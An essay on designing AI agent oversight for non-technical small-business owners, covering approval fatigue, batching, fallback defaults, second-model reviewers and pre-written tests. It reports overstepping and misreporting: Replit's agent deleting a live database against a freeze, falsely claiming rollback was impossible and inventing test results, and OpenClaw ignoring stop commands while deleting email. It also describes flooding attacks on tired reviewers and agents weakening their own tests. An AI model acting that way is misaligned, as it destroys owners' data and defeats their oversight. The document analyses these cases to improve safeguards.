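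Turan applied this to 125 programming actions, most of them deliberately hard to classify. A language model scored the risk of the unclear ones, and the agent escalated every action above a chosen score. Dangerous actions ran without review if the agent escalated too few, but if it escalated too many, the reviewer was tired by the time some of the dangerous ones arrived.

| Requests before tiring (*C*) | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Dangerous actions that got through when the agent escalated everything |
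|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything was worse in all three cases. This follows, as Turan says, from the assumption that reviewers tire. Nobody has fitted the model's fatigue curve to real people. The model also overestimates reviewers by assuming they start out perfect, while Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands from the beginning. It seems safe to conclude that even a harmless prompt the owner answers correctly leaves her less attention for the next one.

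An attacker could exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, when the agent escalated 88% of harmless actions, adding 50 of them tired the reviewer enough for the attack to succeed 40% of the time. When the agent escalated 26%, the attack always failed until the attacker had added about 100. A daily limit on routine requests therefore also gives the owner some protection against deliberate flooding.

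### Watching instead of approving

Experienced programmers often stop approving each step and watch the agent instead. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

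Anthropic reads this as a change of strategy, in which people let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, points out that even experienced users let more than 90% of work steps pass without intervening. Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default at the time, so part of the change may reflect people changing that default.

An owner who can't read the work would find this hard to copy, because the most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. She could more easily notice that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17% of interruptions), or tell it that her requirements had changed (5%). Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release. It expects the change to be slower, or to take another form, in fields where checking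 the work requires the same expertise as doing it.

A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), is somewhat encouraging for owners. Claude rated how well people understood their task in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. The rating didn't depend on programming skill. An accountant who had never used Python but knew exactly which rules a script had to enforce would count as an expert. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of novices' sessions failed without producing any code, compared with 5–7% of everyone else's.

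Occupation mattered less. Among sessions that produced code, Claude could verify success in 34% of those run by people in software jobs and 29% of those run by people in other jobs. But these people had chosen to use a programming tool, which many owners never would. A session that Claude counts as a success can also leave a security hole, so the study is better evidence about getting work done than about catching harm.

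An owner can probably make part of the change if she watches results instead of the work. The agent's software could show the baker how many orders came in today compared with last Tuesday, how much money the agent has spent and how many customers it has written to. She would also need a stop button on her phone. This works for problems that develop over hours, such as a steady fall in orders. It can't help with a deletion that takes nine seconds, so the agent still has to ask before doing anything like that.

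### Ten minutes a day

A designer can budget the owner's attention. Suppose the baker has ten minutes a day for her agent. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people who used the ledger took a median of 33.2 seconds per decision, so ten minutes would cover 18 decisions. In Yan's experiment, people who approved every action took an average of 7.9 seconds, so ten minutes would cover about 76.

The faster rate came with more mistaken approvals, though no study has varied speed alone. People using the ledger approved 24.2% of unsafe requests, while Yan's faster participants approved 40.3% of the overreach in a different task.

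These rates can at least show what a designer has to weigh. Suppose the agent has 76 possible requests in a day. The baker could answer all of them in eight seconds each, or a filter could pick 18 for her to read carefully and let the other 58 actions run. In the first case, at the rate from Yan, 40.3% of the harmful actions would go ahead. In the second, a harmful action would go ahead if the filter missed it, or if the filter caught it but the baker approved it. If the filter catches a share *s* of the harmful actions, the share that goes ahead is

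1 − *s* × (1 − 0.242) = 1 − 0.758*s*

This is below 40.3% only if *s* is above about 79%. A filter that catches fewer would leave her worse off than hurrying through everything. But if she refused only 13.6% of harmful requests when hurried, as Anthropic's testers did, the filter would be an improvement if it caught at least 18%. So the filter can be less accurate if her quick judgements are weaker.

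Grouping requests saves her much more time than hurrying does, because the budget also has to cover the time she needs to get back to work after each interruption. If that takes a minute (an invented figure), she can make only six careful decisions in ten minutes when requests arrive one at a time. Answering each in eight seconds would raise that to eight decisions. If she answers the requests in two sittings, she can make 14 careful decisions in the same ten minutes.

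### Grouping and timing requests

Batches work best when the requests in them are related. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the agent finish a logical unit of work and then show all the changes for review at once. The baker could see everything about Friday's payment change in one message and answer each decision separately. With a single "approve all" button, one careless tap could approve a harmful item along with the rest.

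Batching also delays the agent, and a mistake in an early step can ruin the later work that depends on it. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites a study in which 48 participants preferred to confirm intermediate steps rather than wait until the end. The agent should therefore stop and wait for an answer before starting work that would take a lot of effort to redo, even if the batch is still small.

Notices can go into a daily or weekly digest, which needs no reply. The owner may never open it, so the designer should assume that nobody has reviewed its contents and include only actions the owner can still reverse when she reads it. The digest should list unusual items first, such as a refund to a customer who has never asked for one before.

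For everything else, the designer can set levels that decide when a request reaches her.

| Level | Example at the bakery | When the baker hears about it | What she has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loss is under way and she can stop it | Customers are paying, but their orders aren't arriving | At once, at any hour | Close the online shop |
| A serious decision with a deadline | The database change before Friday | At the next sitting, at least a day ahead | Choose between the options |
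| A small decision that can wait | A customer wants to swap one cake for another | At the next sitting | Answer yes or no |
| A finished action she can reverse | The agent moved a flour delivery by a day | In the digest | Nothing |

If the agent chose the level for each request, it might mark too many as urgent. Fixed rules are more predictable, but people differ about what counts as risky. Turan had a language model label the 125 programming actions in the roles of three reviewers. It labeled 87 of them safe in the "pragmatic" role and 45 in the "cautious" role. Real people might differ more or less, so the owner should be able to move a kind of request up or down a level.

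Quiet hours protect the owner's sleep and busiest work. A baker who gets up at three may be asleep by eight in the evening, so a request that needs an answer before morning has to reach her in the afternoon. The agent therefore has to look ahead for deadlines, and some work will wait overnight. Only requests at the first level in the table should override quiet hours, because she may silence the agent altogether if others do.

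On days when there are more requests than the budget allows, the agent can start with those where an answer is likely to prevent the largest loss per minute of the owner's time, and postpone whatever can wait.

The agent can also save her attention by applying a refusal to more than one command. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. The paper recommends letting people specify whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach. If the baker won't let the agent email her customers, she shouldn't have to refuse again when it proposes to text them.

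### Friction for the grave cases

All of these remedies make the owner's work easier, but Mitchell and colleagues think agents already make it too easy to stop thinking. A person who oversees an agent needs to pay attention, follow what the agent is doing and know the work. Automation gives her fewer chances to practise all three, so she is least prepared in the rare case when she has to step in, a problem the researchers describe as "oversight degrades the overseer." They also warn that agents trained on people's approvals may learn to produce whatever tired people approve.

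They recommend adding friction at chosen moments. Before a serious decision, for example, the system can ask the person what evidence would change her mind. They also recommend breaks, shared shifts and regular practice without AI.

Anthropic and Turan argue the opposite, that each extra prompt uses up attention and that a person who has had too many provides very little protection. Mitchell and colleagues also want agents to act without asking inside set limits and to group related actions for review, but the two sides disagree about what happens to people once most of the prompts are gone. Anthropic measured whether people caught a command within one session, while Mitchell and colleagues worry about skills that fade with extended use. They rely on research on other kinds of automation and some early studies of AI users, and ran no experiment of their own, so the long-term effect on owners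 is still a guess.

For an owner without technical skills to lose, the argument applies to knowledge of the business. If the agent handles every order for a year, the baker may no longer know that most weekend orders come in on Thursday evening, and the agent depends on her for facts like that. Going through a week's orders herself now and then would probably help her more than extra approval prompts. Some of the other suggestions don't fit a one-person business, because she has no one to share shifts with and no one without a stake in the result to do the review.

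Friction still makes sense when an action could do serious and permanent damage. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even in auto mode. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a design in which the owner can approve a request with one tap only if the software hasn't flagged it as risky. From a notification on a locked phone, the owner can refuse a request but not approve it. This is safer but slower, and it could be a nuisance for a baker with flour on her hands. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that people may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI.

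The extra step should make the owner use something she knows. Many programs ask people to type "DELETE" before erasing something, which takes effort but no thought. Before the bakery's agent permanently deletes last year's orders, it could show the baker the list and ask her to mark any customer who is still waiting for a cake. She might then notice the couple who ordered their wedding cake 14 months ahead. This could take several minutes, which is reasonable once a year. If the agent asked every week, she would probably start answering "none" without looking.

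## Handling requests the owner cannot answer

Grouping and timing requests saves the baker's attention, but there are some requests she couldn't answer even if she had all day. Sorting requests in advance removes many of these, though an agent will sometimes encounter a fault that its designer never listed. The designer therefore has to decide beforehand what the agent will do when it gets no usable answer.

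### How a request becomes unanswerable

| What the agent asks for | Example at the bakery | Why effort doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Technical work | "Run this command on the server and send me the output." | She has never used a server and could damage the site. |
| A technical judgement | "Is it safe to upgrade the shop software?" | She can't tell what an upgrade might break. |
| A fact she never had | "Which plug-in did the last developer use for refunds?" | Nobody told her, and she doesn't know where to look. |
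| A choice among options that are all wrong | "Should I keep card numbers with the orders or in a separate file?" | The bakery shouldn't keep card numbers at all. |
| An answer after the moment has passed | At 2 a.m., the agent asks for a login code that expires in ten minutes. | She gets up at three. |

An owner who does technical work for an agent may add only mistakes. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) considered factory operators who only carry out a computer's instructions, and concluded that the computer might as well operate a more reliable device. The baker is in the same position if she copies a command into one window and its output into another.

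Some technical judgements are hard even for specialists. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a person who approves an agent's actions has to assess each decision "as a task expert". They add that even a simple-sounding question, such as why the agent chose a particular tool, can be impossible to answer in practice.

When an agent offers only wrong options, the mistake is hard to notice because the owner can still pick one. If a bakery owner chooses to store card numbers in a separate file, the log will show that she made the decision, and nobody will ask whether the bakery should keep the numbers at all. A "none of these" button wouldn't help much, since she has no reason to press it. The agent has to check its options before offering them, for example against the payment provider's rules.

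Acting on a late answer can do harm. Suppose the agent asks on Tuesday whether it may delete 12 abandoned orders, and the baker says yes on Saturday. Some of those customers may have come back and paid in the meantime. Her approval should therefore expire, and the agent should check the orders again before it deletes anything.

### What owners do instead

An owner who can't answer a request may approve it anyway, reply "you decide", ask another AI, leave it unanswered or give up the project. The evidence comes mainly from surveys, informal accounts and sessions with coding agents, and is too limited to show how often each happens.

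The closest evidence on approval is Yan's experiment with people outside the software industry. Of the 35 who set their own rules, 33 approved at least one action that went beyond the agent's task. But the prompts described each action in plain language, so many of these people probably understood what they were approving. Owners who see raw commands might approve such actions more often, or might refuse them out of fear.

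An owner who replies "you decide" is delegating one decision, much as many non-programmers already delegate coding. In the survey by Fawzy and colleagues, non-developers agreed (median 4 out of 5) that they let the AI write most or all of the code with little intervention. Novices and professionals were neutral (median 3). Non-developers were also less likely to give the AI detailed background, such as data or examples.

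Research on recorded coding sessions offers little evidence about the reply "You decide". *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) builds simulated users from such sessions and instructs them to treat an agent's question as "an invitation, not an obligation". That is a rule for the simulation, so it can't show how often real people ignore questions. *SWE-chat* (2026) collects real sessions and labels the moments when people correct the agent, reject its work, report a failure or interrupt it, but "You decide" fits none of these four labels.

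Some of the user reactions in *SWE-chat* took no programming knowledge, so the baker could react the same way. In one session, the agent reported a successful fix, and the user sent a screenshot showing that the feature was still broken. In another, the user asked for a change to a text file, but the agent started installing software, so the user interrupted and repeated the original request word for word.

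People also take the problem to another AI. *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026) tested software that turns the record of a failed agent run into an explanation, then interviewed its 20 participants. The non-technical ones had mostly used ChatGPT to understand such failures, and complained that its explanations were sometimes too detailed and sometimes too general. One participant said that AI systems explain things well, "but I still don't know what to tell my team to change." An owner who works alone doesn't have a team to make the change. The other AI also has only the information the owner pastes into it, and the owner might paste a password or a customer's address by accident.

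Some people give up. In *Vibe Coding in Practice*, 11% of the experiences people described involved code that broke down or a project they abandoned, compared with 64% that involved quick success. The true share of failures may be higher, since people who give up have less reason to write about it. Fawzy and colleagues found that non-developers agreed (median 4) that they sometimes abandon a task when the AI's output becomes too messy, but professionals gave a similar answer (3.5), so giving up is not limited to people who can't code.

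These reactions are hard to recognise in an agent's log, because each one resembles something harmless.

| What the owner does | What the log contains | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Approves blindly | A quick yes | The request was simple. |
| Replies "you decide" | An answer with no choice in it | She has no preference. |
| Asks another AI | A long pause, then terms she never uses | A friend who can code helped her. |
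| Leaves the request alone | No reply | She was asleep, or the message never arrived. |
| Gives up the project | No more sessions | The project is finished. |

A designer can add a button labelled "I can't judge this" so that owners can say when a request is beyond them. The agent should treat that answer as neither a yes nor a no. How it should treat "You decide" depends on the question. That reply is a good answer when the agent has asked which of two similar photographs to put on the front page. But if the agent asked for permission to put 37 orders at risk, the reply shows only that the baker hasn't weighed the risk, and the agent still lacks permission.

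### Why removing easy requests leaves the hard ones

Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar industrial processes. She argued that designers of such plants see human operators as unreliable and automate as much as they can. But they still leave the operators "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". The operators end up with an arbitrary collection of jobs and little support for doing them.

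Automating the easy parts can also make the hard parts harder. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system doesn't have that time, and something has probably already gone wrong. Constant watching doesn't solve this, because even a highly motivated person can't stay alert for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

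Filtering out an agent's easy requests also raises the share of the remaining requests that the owner can't answer. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent produces 100 requests in a month and the baker can't answer 10 of them. The designer then adds standing rules and automated review, which settle 85 of the easy ones. She still can't answer 10 of the 15 requests that reach her, so the share has risen from one in ten to two in three.

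If *N* is the number of requests, *u* the number she can't answer and *e* the number of easy ones that the filter removes, the unanswerable share of what remains is

*u* / (*N* − *e*)

With the bakery's figures, the share is 20% after the filter has removed 50 easy requests, 50% after 80, and 100% after all 90.

The filter still spares the baker 85 interruptions and adds no hard requests, but her answers to the remaining requests protect her less on average. Suppose her discrimination is 0.54 on the requests she can answer, as in Yan's experiment, and zero on the rest, and that harmful requests are equally common in both groups. Her average is then 0.49 across all 100 requests but 0.18 across the remaining 15. A designer who measured her answers before adding the filter would trust them too much afterwards. The baker may also conclude that the agent's messages never make sense and stop reading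 them, including the five she could have answered.

Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, since their operators so rarely get to practise. That is sensible for a chemical plant but impractical for a bakery. Bainbridge's doubt about unskilled supervisors does apply to a bakery. As *The ironies of human factors* (2025) puts it, they wouldn't know what they were looking at and would be useless if they had to take over.

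The designer therefore has to reduce the number of unanswerable requests from 10. If better questions make six of them answerable and a specialist takes two, the baker receives 13 requests and can't answer two of them.

### Two agents that deleted their owners' data

Two well-known incidents show what an owner can do after an agent has gone wrong. Neither agent asked its owner anything beforehand, so neither had sent a request the owner could not answer.

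In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, even though he had declared a freeze on all changes. Fortune reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent replied that it had run commands without authorization and ignored instructions not to proceed without human approval.

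According to reports listed on the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, the agent falsely claimed that a rollback was impossible, which delayed the recovery. The agent had also reportedly invented test results and data.

A clearer instruction would probably not have prevented the deletion, since Lemkin had reportedly repeated his several times. He couldn't have told from the agent's messages whether his data still existed, but he could have kept a copy of the database somewhere the agent couldn't reach and checked the agent's claim about recovery in Replit's quick-start guide. Lemkin told Fortune that he would challenge such a claim in future. Fortune calls him a tech entrepreneur but opens its story with "a software engineer's experiment", so it is unclear how closely he resembles an owner who can't code.

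Replit's chief executive said the company was working on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without letting it change the code. Such a mode would have protected Lemkin better than the freeze, which was only an instruction to the agent.

The other incident is the email deletion at Meta. It happened to Summer Yue, whom Fortune (2026) describes as the company's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research". In February 2026, she asked an agent called OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. According to her explanation, reproduced in Willison (2026), the same instruction had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered "compaction", in which the software shortens the conversation record to make room. Her instruction was lost in the process.

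At 6:00 p.m., she asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02, and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, including one it labelled the "nuclear option", to discard every email older than 15 February that wasn't on a list to keep.

Yue couldn't stop the agent by messaging it from her phone, however she worded the messages. She could have set its access before starting so that it could read email but not delete any. She could also have tried it on a copy of the full inbox, since a short test can't show whether an agent will keep following an instruction throughout a long job. According to Futurism's *Safety Last*, she called what happened a "rookie mistake" and said she had become overconfident.

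The owner in this incident had technical expertise, so her case can't show how much harm a lack of technical knowledge does. She realised within about a minute that something was wrong and knew how to end the program, but she still lost the emails. A baker in the same position might not even have known which program to close. The incident does suggest that explaining more to an owner isn't enough if she has no working way to stop the agent.

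### What products do when nobody replies

Products differ in how long they wait for an answer. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes the settings in Claude Code. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* is a guide for developers building agents on Cloudflare's cloud service.

| Product and setting | What happens without an answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual mode | The agent stops and asks before most actions that change files, run commands or use the network. |
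| Claude Code, "dontAsk" mode | The software refuses any action that would have needed a prompt, with some exceptions for add-ons. |
| Cloudflare, question from a connected tool | The agent typically waits minutes. |
| Cloudflare, approval within a longer task | The task can wait for months or years. |
| Cloudflare, approval for an action in code the model wrote | The request stays open until an expiry time that the developer sets. |

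Cloudflare's guide also includes sample code for approving an expense claim. The code waits seven days, reports that it is "escalating to manager", and then ends the run with an error. Another sample sends a reminder after four hours and escalates after 24. In both samples, the escalation is only a line of text, so the developer has to add the step that contacts somebody. A designer who copied either sample for the bakery would have to name a real person to contact, since the baker has no manager.

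Waiting is harmless as long as nothing expires. Refusing at once suits automated jobs that nobody is watching, as Anthropic recommends, but the baker would find some of her work undone and might not know why. Ending the run gives a clear result but could leave a change half finished.

Yan's permission software asks the user when it can't classify an action or its confidence is too low. This is safer than letting the action run, but it assumes that the user can answer. A fault in the software can therefore send the owner more hard requests.

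An agent needs a safe default for when no usable answer comes, which is an action that loses nothing the owner can't restore. Bainbridge's advice on when to shut down a plant is a good basis for choosing one. She wrote that the system should stop automatically if stopping is simple and cheap. The baker's agent can do this before it starts a database change. Other processes, such as a flight, can't simply stop, so someone or something has to stabilise them first. Halfway through a database change, the shop may be unable to read its orders, so the agent has to finish the change or restore the backup before it stops.

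Some failures take seconds, so only an automatic response is fast enough. Bainbridge thought designers shouldn't build a plant if they can't make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. By the same reasoning, if nothing can block an agent from deleting a live database in nine seconds, the agent shouldn't have access to that database.

Waiting can also be unsafe, because the bakery's payments will stop on Friday if the owner never answers. Bainbridge also warned that automatic systems can hide a fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control, and wrote that they "should fail obviously". An agent that restarts the payment software every night should therefore tell the baker, even though her shop seems to work.

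### The fallback sequence

The designer can give the agent a fixed sequence to follow when it gets stuck.

1. Try another route that needs nothing from the owner. The route has to stay within the agent's existing permissions, and it mustn't weaken a protection or get around a refusal. The designer should also limit the number of attempts. Otherwise the agent may fall into what one person quoted in *Good Vibrations?* called a "prompt spiral", offering the same approach again and again.
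2. Restate the request as a question about results, if there is an outcome that the owner can check or choose.
3. Take the safe default if she gives no usable answer. The designer chooses this default in advance, and the request tells the owner what it is.
4. Preserve the state of the work and the way back. The agent keeps a tested backup, the exact error message, a list of what it has changed and the steps for undoing each change.
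5. Pass the problem to someone competent, with enough information to avoid starting again.
6. Stop, and tell the owner plainly what remains undone.

If a loss is already under way, the agent should take the safe default immediately and look for other options afterwards. For example, if customers are paying for orders that never arrive, the agent should close the online shop before investigating.

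The last step matters because an owner can't act on a problem she doesn't know about. The agent should report what it has finished, what it hasn't, and what will happen if nobody acts. It should never declare data unrecoverable on its own judgement. Lemkin's agent made that mistake, and an owner who believes such a claim may stop looking for a backup that exists.

### A bakery request in the fallback sequence

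Suppose the agent has changed the bakery's database on Wednesday as planned, and the old payment connection still works. The payment provider then refuses to switch on the new connection until the bakery proves that it owns its web address. The agent's instinctive request might be:

> Add the TXT record below at your DNS provider and confirm once it has propagated.

The baker can't answer this request because she can't do the technical work and doesn't know which company manages the address. A web designer set it up for her years ago and has since moved away.

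The agent first tries adding a file to the website, which the provider sometimes accepts as proof, but the provider rejects it. The agent also uses a public register to find the company that manages the address, but it has no login there. It could open an account with a different payment provider in the baker's name, but it doesn't because she has never given it permission.

The agent then asks her which result she would prefer if the new connection isn't ready by Friday. She can close the online shop, or let customers send unpaid orders that she confirms by phone. The agent says it will choose the unpaid orders if she hasn't replied by noon on Thursday. She replies, "You decide."

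This is a matter of preference, so the agent can accept her reply. It chooses the default it named, because closing the shop would turn customers away, while an unpaid order still gives her a name and phone number. An order doesn't count until she has called the customer, so she won't bake a wedding cake that nobody pays for. The agent tests the new order form on a copy of the shop and sets it to replace the payment page when the old connection ends.

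Next, the agent leaves the new connection in place but switched off, ready for whoever completes the proof of ownership. It saves the provider's instructions and refusal, and keeps the old payment page so that it can restore the page.

The support staff at the company that manages the address are competent to make the change, but they will want to hear from the owner, not from her agent. The agent therefore writes a note that the baker can read to them over the phone. On Thursday afternoon, it sends her this message and stops:

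> Card payments in your online shop will stop tomorrow. I couldn't prevent this. The payment company wants proof that the bakery owns its web address, and the proof has to go into an account that I can't open. From tomorrow, customers can still send you orders, but they can't pay online. Each new order will be marked "not confirmed" until you phone the customer. Orders already paid for will stay as they are. To get card payments back, you'll need to phone the company that looks after your web address. Its number is below, with a note you can read out. They may ask for proof of who you are. You don't need to change any settings. I've stopped working on this, but I'll finish the job once you tell me they've given you access to the account.

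If she puts off the call, she will spend part of every morning phoning customers, which should remind her to make it.

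## Bringing in expert judgement the owner lacks

The baker can tell whether her phone call worked by seeing whether card payments come back, but she needs a qualified reviewer to check whether her customers' data is safe. She couldn't tell a thorough review from a careless one. People often buy work they can't judge from dentists, garages and roofers, and economists have studied how sellers cheat them and what prevents it.

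### Buying work one can't assess

A credence good is a good or service whose seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) gives the example of a garage that replaces a car's engine when it only needed an adjustment. The car runs, so the driver can't tell that he paid for too much. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck et al.) mentions another definition, which covers qualities that are hard to judge even after the purchase, such as whether fishermen caught a tuna without harming dolphins. Security fits this second definition, because a website with a hole in its login looks just like a safe one until someone uses the hole.

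A seller such as a garage can do too little (undertreatment), do too much (overtreatment), or do a small job and bill for a large one (overcharging). Which of these happens depends on what the customer can check. If he pays only when the car runs but never sees the repair, the garage gains most by overcharging. If he asks for the old parts, the garage can't bill for a part it didn't replace, but it can replace one that was fine. A customer who can neither see the work nor refuse to pay when it fails pays for the expensive repair and gets the cheap one. If he expects this and the cheap repair isn't worth that much to him, the garage loses his business.

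Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than doctors and their families were. In a later field experiment, Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2016), *Insurance coverage of customers induces dishonesty of sellers in markets for credence goods*, test customers took computers with a prepared fault to repair shops. The average bill was about €70. It rose by more than 80% when the customer mentioned that an insurer would pay, mainly because shops replaced too many parts and overcharged for their time. An owner should therefore probably avoid telling an engineer at the start that she'll pay any price.

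A second opinion makes cheating less attractive, since the first seller may lose the job, but the buyer has to pay for two diagnoses. Suppose an engineer wants $600 to rebuild the bakery's order form, a small fix would cost $100, and another engineer charges $80 for a diagnosis. If that diagnosis is reliable, it is worth buying when the chance that the small fix is enough exceeds 16%, which is the $80 fee divided by the $500 the small fix would save. Dulleck and Kerschbamer derive much the same comparison for markets where customers can't see the repair, finding that customers may start visiting two experts if a diagnosis costs less than the chance of a minor fault multiplied by the difference in cost between a major and a minor repair.

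If one expert diagnoses a fault and another repairs it, the first has no financial reason to recommend unnecessary work. Similarly, a doctor who doesn't sell drugs gains nothing by prescribing more of them. But using two experts is wasteful when finding the fault is most of the work, as with a broken part deep inside a gearbox.

A warranty makes the seller pay for doing too little. It works less well if a poor repair holds for several months, because a warranty long enough to cover the eventual failure also covers faults the seller didn't cause, and gives the customer less reason to take care. Reputation helps when sellers need their customers to return, but a mechanic who wants to look honest may avoid recommending an expensive repair that the car needs.

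### From garages to agents

An agent's work can be a credence good too. Anthropic's *Project Deal* describes a marketplace where agents bargained on people's behalf without consulting them. In two of the four runs, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. People with the weaker agent got worse prices. But they rated their deals about as fair, at 4.06 against 4.05 for people with the stronger agent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*. Of 28 participants who had used both, 11 preferred the run with the weaker agent.

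The comparison with a dishonest garage is limited because Dulleck and Kerschbamer deliberately leave out experts who differ in ability and experts whose diagnostic effort nobody can observe. Those are the main worries with an agent, which may report on files it never opened. A warranty can compensate the baker for a mistake and give the agent's maker a reason to improve the agent, but it won't help her find the mistake. She therefore needs checks that catch honest errors as well as arrangements that discourage cheating.

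| Source of judgement | What the owner still decides | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A second model that reviews the work | Which work it must review, and what happens if it objects | Another model run for each review, and delays from false alarms |
| Automated tests written before the work | What must never go wrong, with examples from her business | Some of her time at the start, and updates when the business changes |
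| An engineer on call | Whom to hire, how much to spend and which outcome she prefers | A fee for each job, and perhaps a retainer |
| The platform's own support | Whether its staff may see her data, and how long she can wait | Nothing extra or a dearer plan, plus the wait |

### A second model as reviewer

Another model is the cheapest source of a second opinion. If the agent errs in 10% of jobs and an independent reviewer misses 20% of those errors, 2% of jobs go out with an undetected error. But the reviewer may have learned from much the same material as the agent and so miss the same errors. If it misses 60% of the agent's errors for this reason, at least 6% of jobs go out with an undetected error, even if it catches all the others.

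In general, the share of jobs with an undetected error is

*e* × [*s* + (1 − *s*) × *m*]

where *e* is the agent's error rate, *s* is the share of its errors that fall in a shared blind spot, and *m* is the share of the remaining errors that the reviewer misses. With 10%, 60% and 20%, this gives 6.8%. Adding another reviewer with the same blind spots reduces it only to about 6.2%, whereas two independent reviewers would bring it down to 0.4%.

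Measurements suggest that models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions from one leaderboard. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random picks among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

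These percentages can't simply replace *s* in the formula, because they cover only the questions that both models got wrong. But they show that a reviewer that checks the agent's answer against its own will approve an error if it has made the same one. Kim and colleagues found this when they used models as judges. The judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves because they marked shared mistakes as correct.

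Using a reviewer model from another company gives limited protection against shared errors. Agreement on wrong answers was about seven percentage points higher between models from the same company on the larger of two leaderboards, and two points higher on the smaller. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies. A better reviewer will probably miss fewer errors, but those it misses are more likely to be ones the agent also makes.

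Two studies from 2026 suggest limits to relying on agreement between models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the forecasting errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The models included GPT-4o, which is now old. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, 15 models voted on legal questions. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of them, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote didn't show which one.

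If the agent and its reviewer disagreed, the baker would again be unable to tell which was right. Suppose the agent makes errors in ten of 100 jobs. The reviewer misses six of them because it shares the agent's blind spots, and it misses 20% of the other four. It also wrongly objects to 5% of the 90 good jobs. On average, it would catch 3.2 errors and raise 4.5 false alarms, so more than half of its objections would be mistaken. Instead of asking the baker to choose, the agent should run a test that could settle the disagreement, or pass the question to an engineer if no test can.

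Models will probably differ more reliably in their mistakes if they are given different evidence. The reviewer should receive the owner's original instruction, the changes made and the state of the database before and after, and should assess the changes before reading the agent's explanation. None of these three studies tested one model reviewing another's changes to a working system, so a designer should plant a few known faults to find out what the reviewer misses.

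### Tests written before the work

Automated tests are short programs that check whether software does what it should. They give the owner a way to check the work without relying on the agent's word. An engineer or another model can write them before the agent starts, based on the baker's strangest past orders and on her rules, such as never showing one customer's address to another.

The agent can run these tests but mustn't be able to edit them, or it could make a failing test pass by weakening it. If a rule later turns out to be wrong, the baker should approve a correction written in plain words, such as "Customers may now order up to 24 months ahead", because that is a decision about her shop.

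Tests cover only the cases somebody thought to list. A model that misses the same things as the agent may also leave out the case the agent gets wrong. For payments and private data, it is therefore worth paying an engineer once to add cases neither the baker nor a model would suggest.

### Helping the owner judge for herself

Researchers have also tried to make laypeople better judges by having AI systems argue in front of them. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two models defended opposite answers to a question about a story that the judge couldn't read. Human judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help.

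That result is now mostly of historical interest, and the task was rather favorable to debate because the debaters could quote the story to support their claims. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weaker models as judges. Debate helped them when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but results were mixed on other tasks. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) returned to human judges and tested them on disputed factual claims, including some about COVID-19. People judged more accurately after hearing two opposing AI advisers than after hearing one.

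The baker could use a debate between models if it ended in a claim she can check. She can look at the new list to see whether it has lost three allergy notes, but if the claim is that two database operations might interfere with each other, she can only decide which model sounds more convincing.

Advice from a single model can harm people's judgement. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* describes five experiments that Walter Quattrociocchi and two colleagues ran with 3,132 people and published in July 2026. Participants answered hard questions and could always say they didn't know, but they did so far less often when they saw a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, while their confidence almost doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones barely helped. Owners may therefore not use an "I can't judge this" button once the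 agent has suggested an answer.

People who know less about a subject also seem easier to sway. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of AI advice on investments, people with less expertise felt more influenced by the AI and gained more confidence from the conversation. They moved their choices further toward its advice too, though the evidence for that difference was weaker.

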